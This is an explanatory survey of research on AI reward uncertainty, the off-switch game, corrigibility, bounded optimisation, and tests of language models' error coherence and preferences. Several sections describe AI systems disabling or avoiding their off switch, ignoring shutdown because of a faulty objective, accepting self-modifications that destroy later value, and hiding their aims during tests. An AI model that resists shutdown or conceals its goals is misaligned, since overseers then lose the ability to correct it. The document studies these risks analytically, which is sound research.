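*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, notes that the true reward need not be one the designer could have stated, so the robot can consider aims too complicated for her to write down, though these must still include roughly the right ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones. Their simulated designer made only random errors. A real designer who consistently forgot about some kind of harm would mislead the robot in a way the softmax formula doesn't account for.

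### The off-switch game

An uncertain agent could let a human decide instead of avoiding everything unfamiliar. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot whose objective is to satisfy a human's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act at once, bypassing its off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also defer, by proposing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

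Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. The robot's choices have these expected values:

- acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching off: 0
- deferring: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, because the human allows the action only when it is good. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The benefit comes entirely from the human's knowledge, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving its off switch connected if the switch went off at random.

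Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − ε) × 10 − 0.4 × ε × 10 = 6 − 10ε

This is more than 2 only if ε is below 0.4. The same calculation works for any action that is worth +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise. When p is above one half, the robot should defer only if ε is less than 1 − p, which means the human must be wrong less often than the robot would be if it acted without asking. A robot that is 99% sure of its action should defer only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

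The threshold is less strict if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 95% and −10 with probability 5%, so that acting is worth 0.45. A human whose choices follow a softmax with β = 0.5 blocks the good action 38% of the time but allows the bad one less than 1% of the time, so deferring to her is worth about 0.59. Although she is wrong 36% of the time overall, the robot should still defer to her because she almost always blocks the bad action.

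Deferring also takes up the human's time. In the first example, a penalty of more than 4 points for deferring would outweigh the benefit, even with a perfect human. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for oversight, and identifies another disadvantage of asking too often. If the AI asks in every situation, the human can't infer anything from the request about what the AI has seen, so a human who responds by switching the AI off will stop good proposals along with bad ones.

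Designers can't solve these problems by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Exaggerating the uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

Even a perfectly rational human may lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an AI assistant that has obtained some code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

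| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user should allow the code on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average, and block it on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average. This gives an expected value of 1. The expected value rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only when the code is modern. The assistant should therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the user makes no mistakes and shares its goals exactly.

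If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would allow only the matching pairs, for an expected value of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side knows everything the other knows, or can be told all of it, that side can make every decision. But giving the human only a little more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less often.

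### Confident and wrong

In these games the robot's beliefs about the human are correct, which favours letting it overrule her. Milli and colleagues compare a robot that follows every order with one that infers the human's preferences from her orders and acts on those preferences. If the human isn't perfectly rational and the robot's model of her is right, the robot that infers preferences does better. It also becomes less obedient as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

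A robot obeys too little if its model omits something its user cares about. Suppose the user tells it to carry a tray the long way round to avoid waking the baby. If the robot's model doesn't include the baby, the robot will treat the order as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that adding irrelevant features to the model made the robot more obedient. They recommend designs that err towards obedience while the models remain unreliable.

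*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly an AI can behave when its program contains an error. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general setting for the off-switch game, an AI tries to maximise a human's reward without knowing exactly what that reward is. Carey's AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. If so, the AI calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

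Both numbers are larger than 1, so the faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human tells it. It is still uncertain about her preferences and may learn from her orders, but none of the possibilities it considers would make her right to object. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5 points. The other cases raise it by at most 1.9, so she would be better off without the AI. Giving her an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no reason to obey it.

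If engineers instead program the AI to shut down on command, regardless of its calculations, the human can order the safe action and press the switch if the AI disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the switch works if it can. Engineers could reward it equally for shutting down and continuing, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch would lead it to do so.

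Carey accepts the theorem about rational humans but objects that it applies only if the AI's prior and its formula for the human's reward are right, while people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. To be safe in this way, an AI would have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and no computer can reason through all possible worlds and values. He recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the AI has some incentive to keep.

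The incentive to defer also fades as the robot learns, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other ways to learn what the human wants may do better to disable the switch before it is confident, gather that information and then decide. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that deferring is worth 5 in the original example. A robot that could study her and reach the right answer 98% of the time would expect 5.8, so it would disable its switch immediately.

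Defenders of the approach correctly reply that the human is better off if the robot is right about its own accuracy. But she is not protected when the robot's model of her is wrong, and small errors in such models can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. Uncertainty about the objective therefore works best against gaps the designer has anticipated, like Alice's missing information about lava, and a separate shutdown mechanism is still needed for other gaps.

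### Building uncertainty into present systems

The robots in these papers have an explicit list of possible rewards, with a probability for each, but a language model has no such list for an engineer to edit. Developers could train several reward models and treat their disagreements as uncertainty about the objective, but reward models that learn from the same biased judgments may make the same mistakes.

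*The Oversight Game* (2025) avoids the need for such a list. The AI decides in each situation whether to act or ask, while a human decides whether to trust the AI or check its work. The AI learns when to ask from the rewards it receives, and it accepts oversight because of those rewards rather than because it is uncertain about what the human wants. This is closer to how companies train AI systems now. However, somebody has to choose the rewards for asking, and those rewards can be wrong like any others.

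Other proposals give up the single reward function. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of its conditions for accepting correction in every environment where the agent can shut down, tamper with its reward or cause a catastrophe. It recommends ranking several objectives in strict order, so that the agent considers its task only after satisfying the safety objectives. No amount of success at the task can then compensate for a loss of safety, which violates the continuity axiom of the rational-choice model.

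### Robots that ask about what they missed

To ask a good question, a robot must identify what it is uncertain about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by guiding it across a table. She keeps the cup upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. From these demonstrations alone, the robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

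The method models the person's attention with a separate β for each feature. If β is close to zero for the laptop, the robot can learn nothing from her demonstrations about how much she cares about it. The method looks for features that vary more than they would if she were controlling them. The robot then tells her that it is uncertain about, for example, the distance to the laptop, and asks for demonstrations that take that distance into account. It learns about the laptop from the new demonstrations and about everything else from the old ones.

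In simulations, the method usually needed fewer extra demonstrations to recover the true reward than asking about random features did. The researchers then tested the questions on 12 people with a real robot arm. Everyone knew that the arm should keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from electronics and people. Three new demonstrations improved the robot's score by 0.021 on average when it had named the feature it was unsure about. The score fell by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed people what it would do.

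Much of this advantage came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When the researchers ignored the question and gave all demonstrations equal weight, the score fell by 0.017 even for people who had heard it. When they applied the special weights in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. The question may therefore help mainly by showing which demonstrations to rely on for which feature. Participants didn't find the work easier with the question, and only five of the 12 preferred it, the same number who preferred to watch the robot first.

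In the experiment with people, the robot always asked about the right feature because the researchers had chosen it in advance. The method also starts from a list of features, so the robot could ask about a laptop that the person had neglected, but not about lava if nobody had listed it.

### People who are unsure of their own tastes

Economists have studied similar uncertainty in people. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered someone who first chooses a menu and later chooses one option from it. If she knows her tastes, a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best option. But many people would rather have both fish and steak available tonight than commit to either this morning. Kreps proved that under certain conditions such a person acts as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. In the usual form of the model, she values a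 menu at

p₁ × (value of the best option under u₁) + … + pₙ × (value of the best option under uₙ)

where u₁ to uₙ are the utility functions she may turn out to have. Suppose she is equally likely to be in the mood for fish or steak, and gets 10 from the right dish and 4 from the wrong one. Either dish alone is worth 7 to her, and a menu with both is worth 10.

The off-switch game uses the same formula. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 because it keeps both "act" and "off" available until someone knows which is better. In the averaging result, by contrast, the agent must pick one option before it learns anything. The main difference between the diner and the robot is that the diner expects to make the later choice herself, while the robot leaves it to someone who may make mistakes.

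A person's choice of menus gives an observer only limited information about what she expects. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model so that the choices determine an essentially unique set of possible future tastes, but not their probabilities. A traveller who pays extra for a refundable ticket may think she will probably cancel, or may think she is unlikely to cancel but that the refund would be very important if she did. To tell which, an observer would also have to see how often she cancels. She also may not be averaging over her possible tastes at all. *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* (Gorno and Natenzon) shows that someone extremely pessimistic about her future tastes, much like the robot that plans for the worst case, would also like larger menus.

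Dean and McNeill's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2014) tested this with online workers who added three-digit numbers for money. A flexible contract might pay $0.20 for 20 correct answers or $0.40 for 50, while the other contracts offered only the lower or the higher target. In the basic version, 35% of workers were willing to pay to have the flexible contract rather than either of the others. Those who paid to keep a target available were also more likely to use it. In a version where the higher target's workload was unpredictable, more workers wanted flexibility, which suggests that uncertainty was the cause. These results exclude nearly half of the workers, who had made clearly inferior choices. Including them raises the 35% to 43%.

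### Preferences with gaps

Uncertainty about one's tastes differs from having no settled preference. The diner will find out this evening whether she wants fish, but someone torn between medicine and music may have no ranking to discover. Nau's *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* shows that, without the completeness axiom, an agent's preferences are represented by a set of expected utilities instead of one. The agent prefers A to B only if A ranks higher under every member of the set. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2012) distinguishes indecision about beliefs from indecision about tastes. A patient may be unable to say how likely a treatment is to work, or may know the odds but be unable to weigh a longer life against a healthier one.

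The averaging result doesn't apply to such an agent, because the agent has no probabilities with which to weight the members of the set. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs uncertainty, incomplete preferences like these, and values that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

The off-switch game shows the appeal and the difficulty of giving a robot a set of utility functions without probabilities. Suppose one function assigns an action +10 and another assigns it −10. Under the first, deferring to a perfectly rational human is as good as acting, and under the second it is better, so the robot prefers to defer. If the human errs even 1% of the time, deferring is worth only 9.9 under the first function, so acting is slightly better. Deferring is still better under the second, so the robot has no preference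 between acting and deferring. Its designers could add a rule that it must defer unless acting is better under every function. But a self-driving car with this rule would have to let the toddler switch it off if even one function in its set counted continuing the journey as harmful.

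## How do limited computation and a wrong objective interact?

The robots in the off-switch game may be uncertain which objective they should pursue, but they compute perfectly. Most real agents have both limited computation and an imperfect objective, and one problem can change the effect of the other. An objective that differs from the designer's can make a limited agent more useful, and some limits on an agent's search reduce the harm from a wrong objective.

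### When the designer's own goal is a poor reward

A chess programmer wants her program to win. If the program looks only three moves ahead and earns points only for checkmate, nearly all its moves look equally good until the game is almost over. It will play much better if it also earns points for capturing pieces, although the programmer doesn't care about captures for their own sake.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, turned this idea into a general problem. The designer has a reward function R, and the agent pursues an internal reward function I as well as its limits allow. For each candidate I, the designer simulates the agent's behaviour and scores it by R. The optimal reward is

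I* = the internal reward function whose resulting behaviour scores highest on R

The designer can always choose R itself, so I* never does worse than R. This extends bounded optimality by treating the reward function as another part of the program that the designer can adjust.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors. One worm sits at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches the worm's location, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

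| Agent | Worms per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Limited bird, reward for eating only | less than 0.01 |
| Limited bird, best internal reward found | 74.5 |
| Bird that keeps track of where it has looked | 115.3 |

The best internal reward gave the bird 0.147 for eating and up to 0.989 for taking an action it had not taken recently in the same situation. This bonus kept the bird moving through the corridors, which partly made up for its poor memory. With a reward for eating alone, the bird ate fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps, probably because its faulty model of the world kept sending it back to places that were now empty.

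In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. A bird that planned zero steps ahead moved at random regardless of its reward. At intermediate planning depths, the best internal reward helped a lot, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning. At eight steps the advantage disappeared, because the bird could plan a route to the worm from anywhere in the grid.

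Sorg and colleagues conjecture that unlimited agents never gain from a different reward. This is true if "unlimited" means that the agent finds the best of all possible behaviours, because an agent pursuing R then already gets the highest possible score on R, and no other reward can improve it.

A reward that suits a limited agent can therefore become a misspecified objective when the agent improves. If the chess program learns to plan fifty moves ahead, it may put off checkmate to capture more pieces first.

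### Added rewards that stop mattering

A bonus reward for surprising observations is meant to encourage exploration, but an agent that receives it may sit forever in front of a television that changes channels at random. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) works out which added rewards avoid this kind of problem.

The safe rewards use the same formula as Ng and colleagues' reward shaping, γ times the new value of a function minus its old value. The difference is that this function, φ, can depend on everything the agent has seen so far, such as how many rooms it has explored. Over a long run, these additions have a discounted total of

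(γφ₁ − φ₀) + γ(γφ₂ − φ₁) + γ²(γφ₃ − φ₂) + … = −φ₀

Every term except the first cancels, provided φ has a limit. The total is the same whatever the agent does, so the additions don't change which way of exploring and learning is best.

The cancellation is incomplete if training consists of separate episodes, because the agent can gain by ending an episode with a high φ. Lidayan and colleagues prove that this advantage eventually becomes negligible if φ has an upper limit and never falls, because at some point φ can hardly rise any further, whatever the agent does.

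They tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. In one version, φ was the number of different levers the agent had tried. Agents with this bonus tried more levers than agents without one and still settled on the right lever. Agents that instead earned a bonus for varying their recent pulls kept switching between the right lever and useless ones.

The bonus for new levers is safe because it stops affecting the agent's choices once there is nothing left to discover. The bird always needs its bonus because the worms keep moving and its memory never improves. An agent with a permanent limitation may therefore need an added reward that would mislead a more capable agent.

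### Tastes that suit a coarse mind

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker applied similar reasoning to human feelings in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). In their model, people choose whatever makes them happiest, and natural selection favours the kind of happiness that makes them most successful at producing food and other goods. Happiness has upper and lower limits, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in happiness is too small.

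Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 100 and she can't notice differences smaller than 5 points. Over her life, a day's harvest may be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 pieces of fruit. Today she can choose a route that yields 50 pieces or one that yields 60. If her happiness rises evenly over the whole range, the better route adds only 1 point and she can't tell which to take. If her happiness instead rises from 0 at 40 pieces to 100 at 70, the better route adds about 33 points and she chooses correctly.

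The narrow scale is useless on a day when every route yields more than 70 pieces, so it has to move as conditions change. Her own past harvests and her neighbours' harvests indicate what is currently possible. Happiness is therefore most useful when it depends on how her harvest compares with both, even if only the amount of fruit matters for survival. Rayo and Becker use this to explain why people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their peers.

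The model shows that such tastes could have evolved this way, but not that they did. People may also care about relative success because high rank brought their ancestors mates and allies. In that case the taste would be useful even to someone who could notice the smallest differences.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

Limited computation does more damage in a model by Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. At each step, their agent picks an action and also picks the policy it will use at the next step. It earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts later rewards by γ, so the most it can expect from any point onwards is 1/(1 − γ). The agent may have any of four imperfections:

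- It makes choices whose expected value is up to ε below the best.
- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε.
- Its beliefs about what will happen next are wrong by up to ε.
- It discounts the future too heavily.

Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent can safely have the power to rewrite itself. It judges every change by its present utility function, so it never accepts one that would make things worse by that standard. Tětek and colleagues found that this protection remains if the agent has the wrong values, beliefs or discount factor but still optimises perfectly. If it chooses imperfectly, its worst possible loss from step t onwards is

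the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

which grows exponentially until nothing is left to lose.

For example, let γ be 0.9, so that at most 10 points are available from any step onwards, and let ε be 0.1. The agent considers a change that would make it useless from step 45. This would destroy all 10 points available from then on, but discounted to the first step they are worth only 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097. The loss is smaller than ε, the agent's margin of error, so it may accept the change.

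An agent whose utility function is wrong by at most ε can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If ε is 0.005 and γ is 0.9, this limit is also 0.1, but it never grows. A perfect optimiser would reject the change because a useless future is clearly worse even by its slightly wrong values.

The exponential growth comes from discounting. The agent makes one early mistake whose harm arrives late, and the harm looks much larger at step 45 than at step 1. If later rewards really matter less, the agent has lost less than 0.1. But if a designer added discounting only to make planning manageable, the people who depend on the agent at step 45 lose everything. Tětek and colleagues point out this difference. They consider only the worst case, and assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that no human corrects it.

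The comparison assumes that the utility function is nearly right in every situation, so it does not show that wrong values are generally less dangerous than poor choices. An objective that ignores something important does not meet this assumption. If ε is 0.5, an agent with the wrong utility function can lose all 10 points from the start.

### Does weaker optimisation limit the harm?

In the school example, a weaker optimiser would have stopped at the best timetable. This suggests that designers could protect people from a wrong objective by making the agent optimise less.

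Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this in *Quantilizers* (2016). The agent starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as what a person might do in its place. It ranks them by its objective and picks at random from the top fraction q, such as the top 1%, keeping their relative probabilities.

Now suppose the objective leaves out some cost, c(a), which is never negative. If p(a) is the ordinary probability of action a, the agent takes it with probability at most p(a)/q. Therefore

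expected cost ≤ (1/q) × Σ p(a)c(a)

This means the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of ordinary behaviour. If one ordinary plan in a million causes a disaster, an agent with q = 1% causes one at most once in 10,000 times. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan has no such limit, because it will choose a disastrous plan every time if that plan scores highest.

However, the agent also misses rare good plans. If one ordinary plan in a million would cure a disease, the agent will find it at most once in 10,000 times. A smaller q lets the agent choose such plans more often but weakens the guarantee. The guarantee also becomes useless if the agent applies the method separately to each step of a long task. With q = 10% and ten steps, the expected harm could be 10 billion times the ordinary level. The designer also needs a source of ordinary actions that are already reasonably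 safe.

Limited computation can provide a similar guarantee. Suppose an agent has time to consider only 100 plans, drawn at random from ordinary ones, and picks the one it rates best. It can choose a disastrous plan only if one is among the 100, so a disaster is at most 100 times as likely as if it had picked a single ordinary plan at random. But if the agent spends the same time improving one plan step by step, it may end up with a plan no person would have tried. Limited computation therefore protects people only if it keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour.

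### Are AI errors consistent or random?

If an AI system has the wrong objective, we might expect it to fail in the same way each time. If it has trouble working out what to do, its failures may vary more. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of each kind of error models make. They used the standard formula

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100, and a model's answers average 110 with a standard deviation of 10. Its average squared error is 200, with 100 from bias and 100 from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share from variance "error-incoherence", which is 50% here.

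The researchers usually asked each model every question at least 30 times. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety, including whether the model would accept being switched off. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

Errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Within a single question, longer attempts also varied more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but their errors on the hardest questions were, if anything, less consistent. In small networks trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function, bias fell faster than variance as the networks grew.

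Averaging several answers reduced variance but not bias. In the example above, averaging ten independent answers would cut the variance from 100 to 10 and its share of the error from 50% to 9%. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts because it can't undo the first one. Hägele and colleagues concluded that when advanced AI fails on hard tasks, the failures will probably look like industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

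In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM criticizes this conclusion because the measure ignores the size of errors. A model with tiny random errors counts as very incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also notes that in another model family, Gemma3, the larger models' errors were more consistent in four of five groups of questions. And an AI that hid its aims during tests could look friendly but erratic.

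The researchers agreed in their replies that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. They still defended the finding about longer tasks and argued that an AI with mostly random errors is at least less likely to pursue the same wrong goal every time.

The finding about longer tasks may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can plausibly support more of the possible answers than a short one. The variation would then come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

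The experiments also provide little evidence about misspecified objectives, because nearly all the tasks had a clear right answer. Hägele and colleagues expect a badly specified objective to matter more as models improve. If a flaw in the objective contributes 4 points to a model's squared error and variance contributes 100, variance accounts for 96% of the error. If a better model has the same flawed objective but cuts the variance to 1, the total error is much smaller, but the flawed objective accounts for 80% of it.

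### Do language models have stable preferences?

A model can pursue a wrong goal consistently only if something like a preference persists from one situation to the next. In 2023, GPT-3.5 chose consistently in budget problems, which seemed to be evidence of such a preference. But Andrews cites a 2025 experiment in which models chose much less consistently when told to act as, for example, an economist or a biotechnology expert. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

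In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return and a standard deviation. Language models literally make softmax choices. They give every possible next word a score, and the usual procedure then picks a word with a probability given by the softmax formula. In models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores for the answers "A" and "B" directly instead of inferring them from choices.

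All twelve models preferred an investment with both a higher return and lower risk. Eleven almost never preferred A to B, B to C, and then C to A, while Claude 4.5 Haiku scored lower on this test, at 0.857 out of 1. But adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others changed the models' relative odds of choosing each of the original two. When two investments were identical, several models nearly always picked the one in the same position.

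Every model disliked risk, but to very different degrees. Buchanan and Foster describe the value of an investment as

return − b × (return² + standard deviation²)

where b measures risk aversion. It was about 0.003 for Qwen 3 (8B) and 0.011 for Ministral 3. Given a choice between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35%, these figures imply that Qwen would usually take the riskier investment and Ministral the safer one. An investor who doesn't state her attitude to risk may therefore get a different portfolio depending on which model she uses. The researchers could also train a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. They tested models answering immediately, so the results may not apply to models that reason first.

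Reasoning does seem to help models choose coherently. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote 100 sets of seven outcomes, with each outcome in a set a little better than the last. They had models choose between each of these outcomes and 30 unrelated ones. As an outcome improves, a model with coherent preferences should choose it at least as often. The table gives the share of comparisons in which this held across all seven levels.

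| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. Still, the smallest model with reasoning did better than the largest without it. This result is compatible with the finding that long reasoning is associated with erratic errors. Hägele and colleagues also found that most models became slightly more consistent when they had a larger reasoning budget, whereas an unusually long attempt within the same budget may be a sign that the model is having difficulty with the task.

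A model's preferences also depend on what it is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. It posed the same questions either plainly or as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models' broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that values one life in country A as much as one in country B when answering a plain question might value it as much as two or three lives in country B when writing a news article. A safety test in one setting is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave in another.

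A model's stable preferences may not affect the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between two outcomes at a time. A utility function fitted to some of these choices predicted the others with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the model's favoured outcomes 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance.

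The models could have done better work, since the text they wrote when urged to try hard was preferred 76.8% of the time. Consequences also had some effect, since their work got worse when success would fund something plainly harmful. So a model that values people of some nationalities above others may act on this when it has to choose between them, but there is no sign that it will write a better essay to help those it favours.
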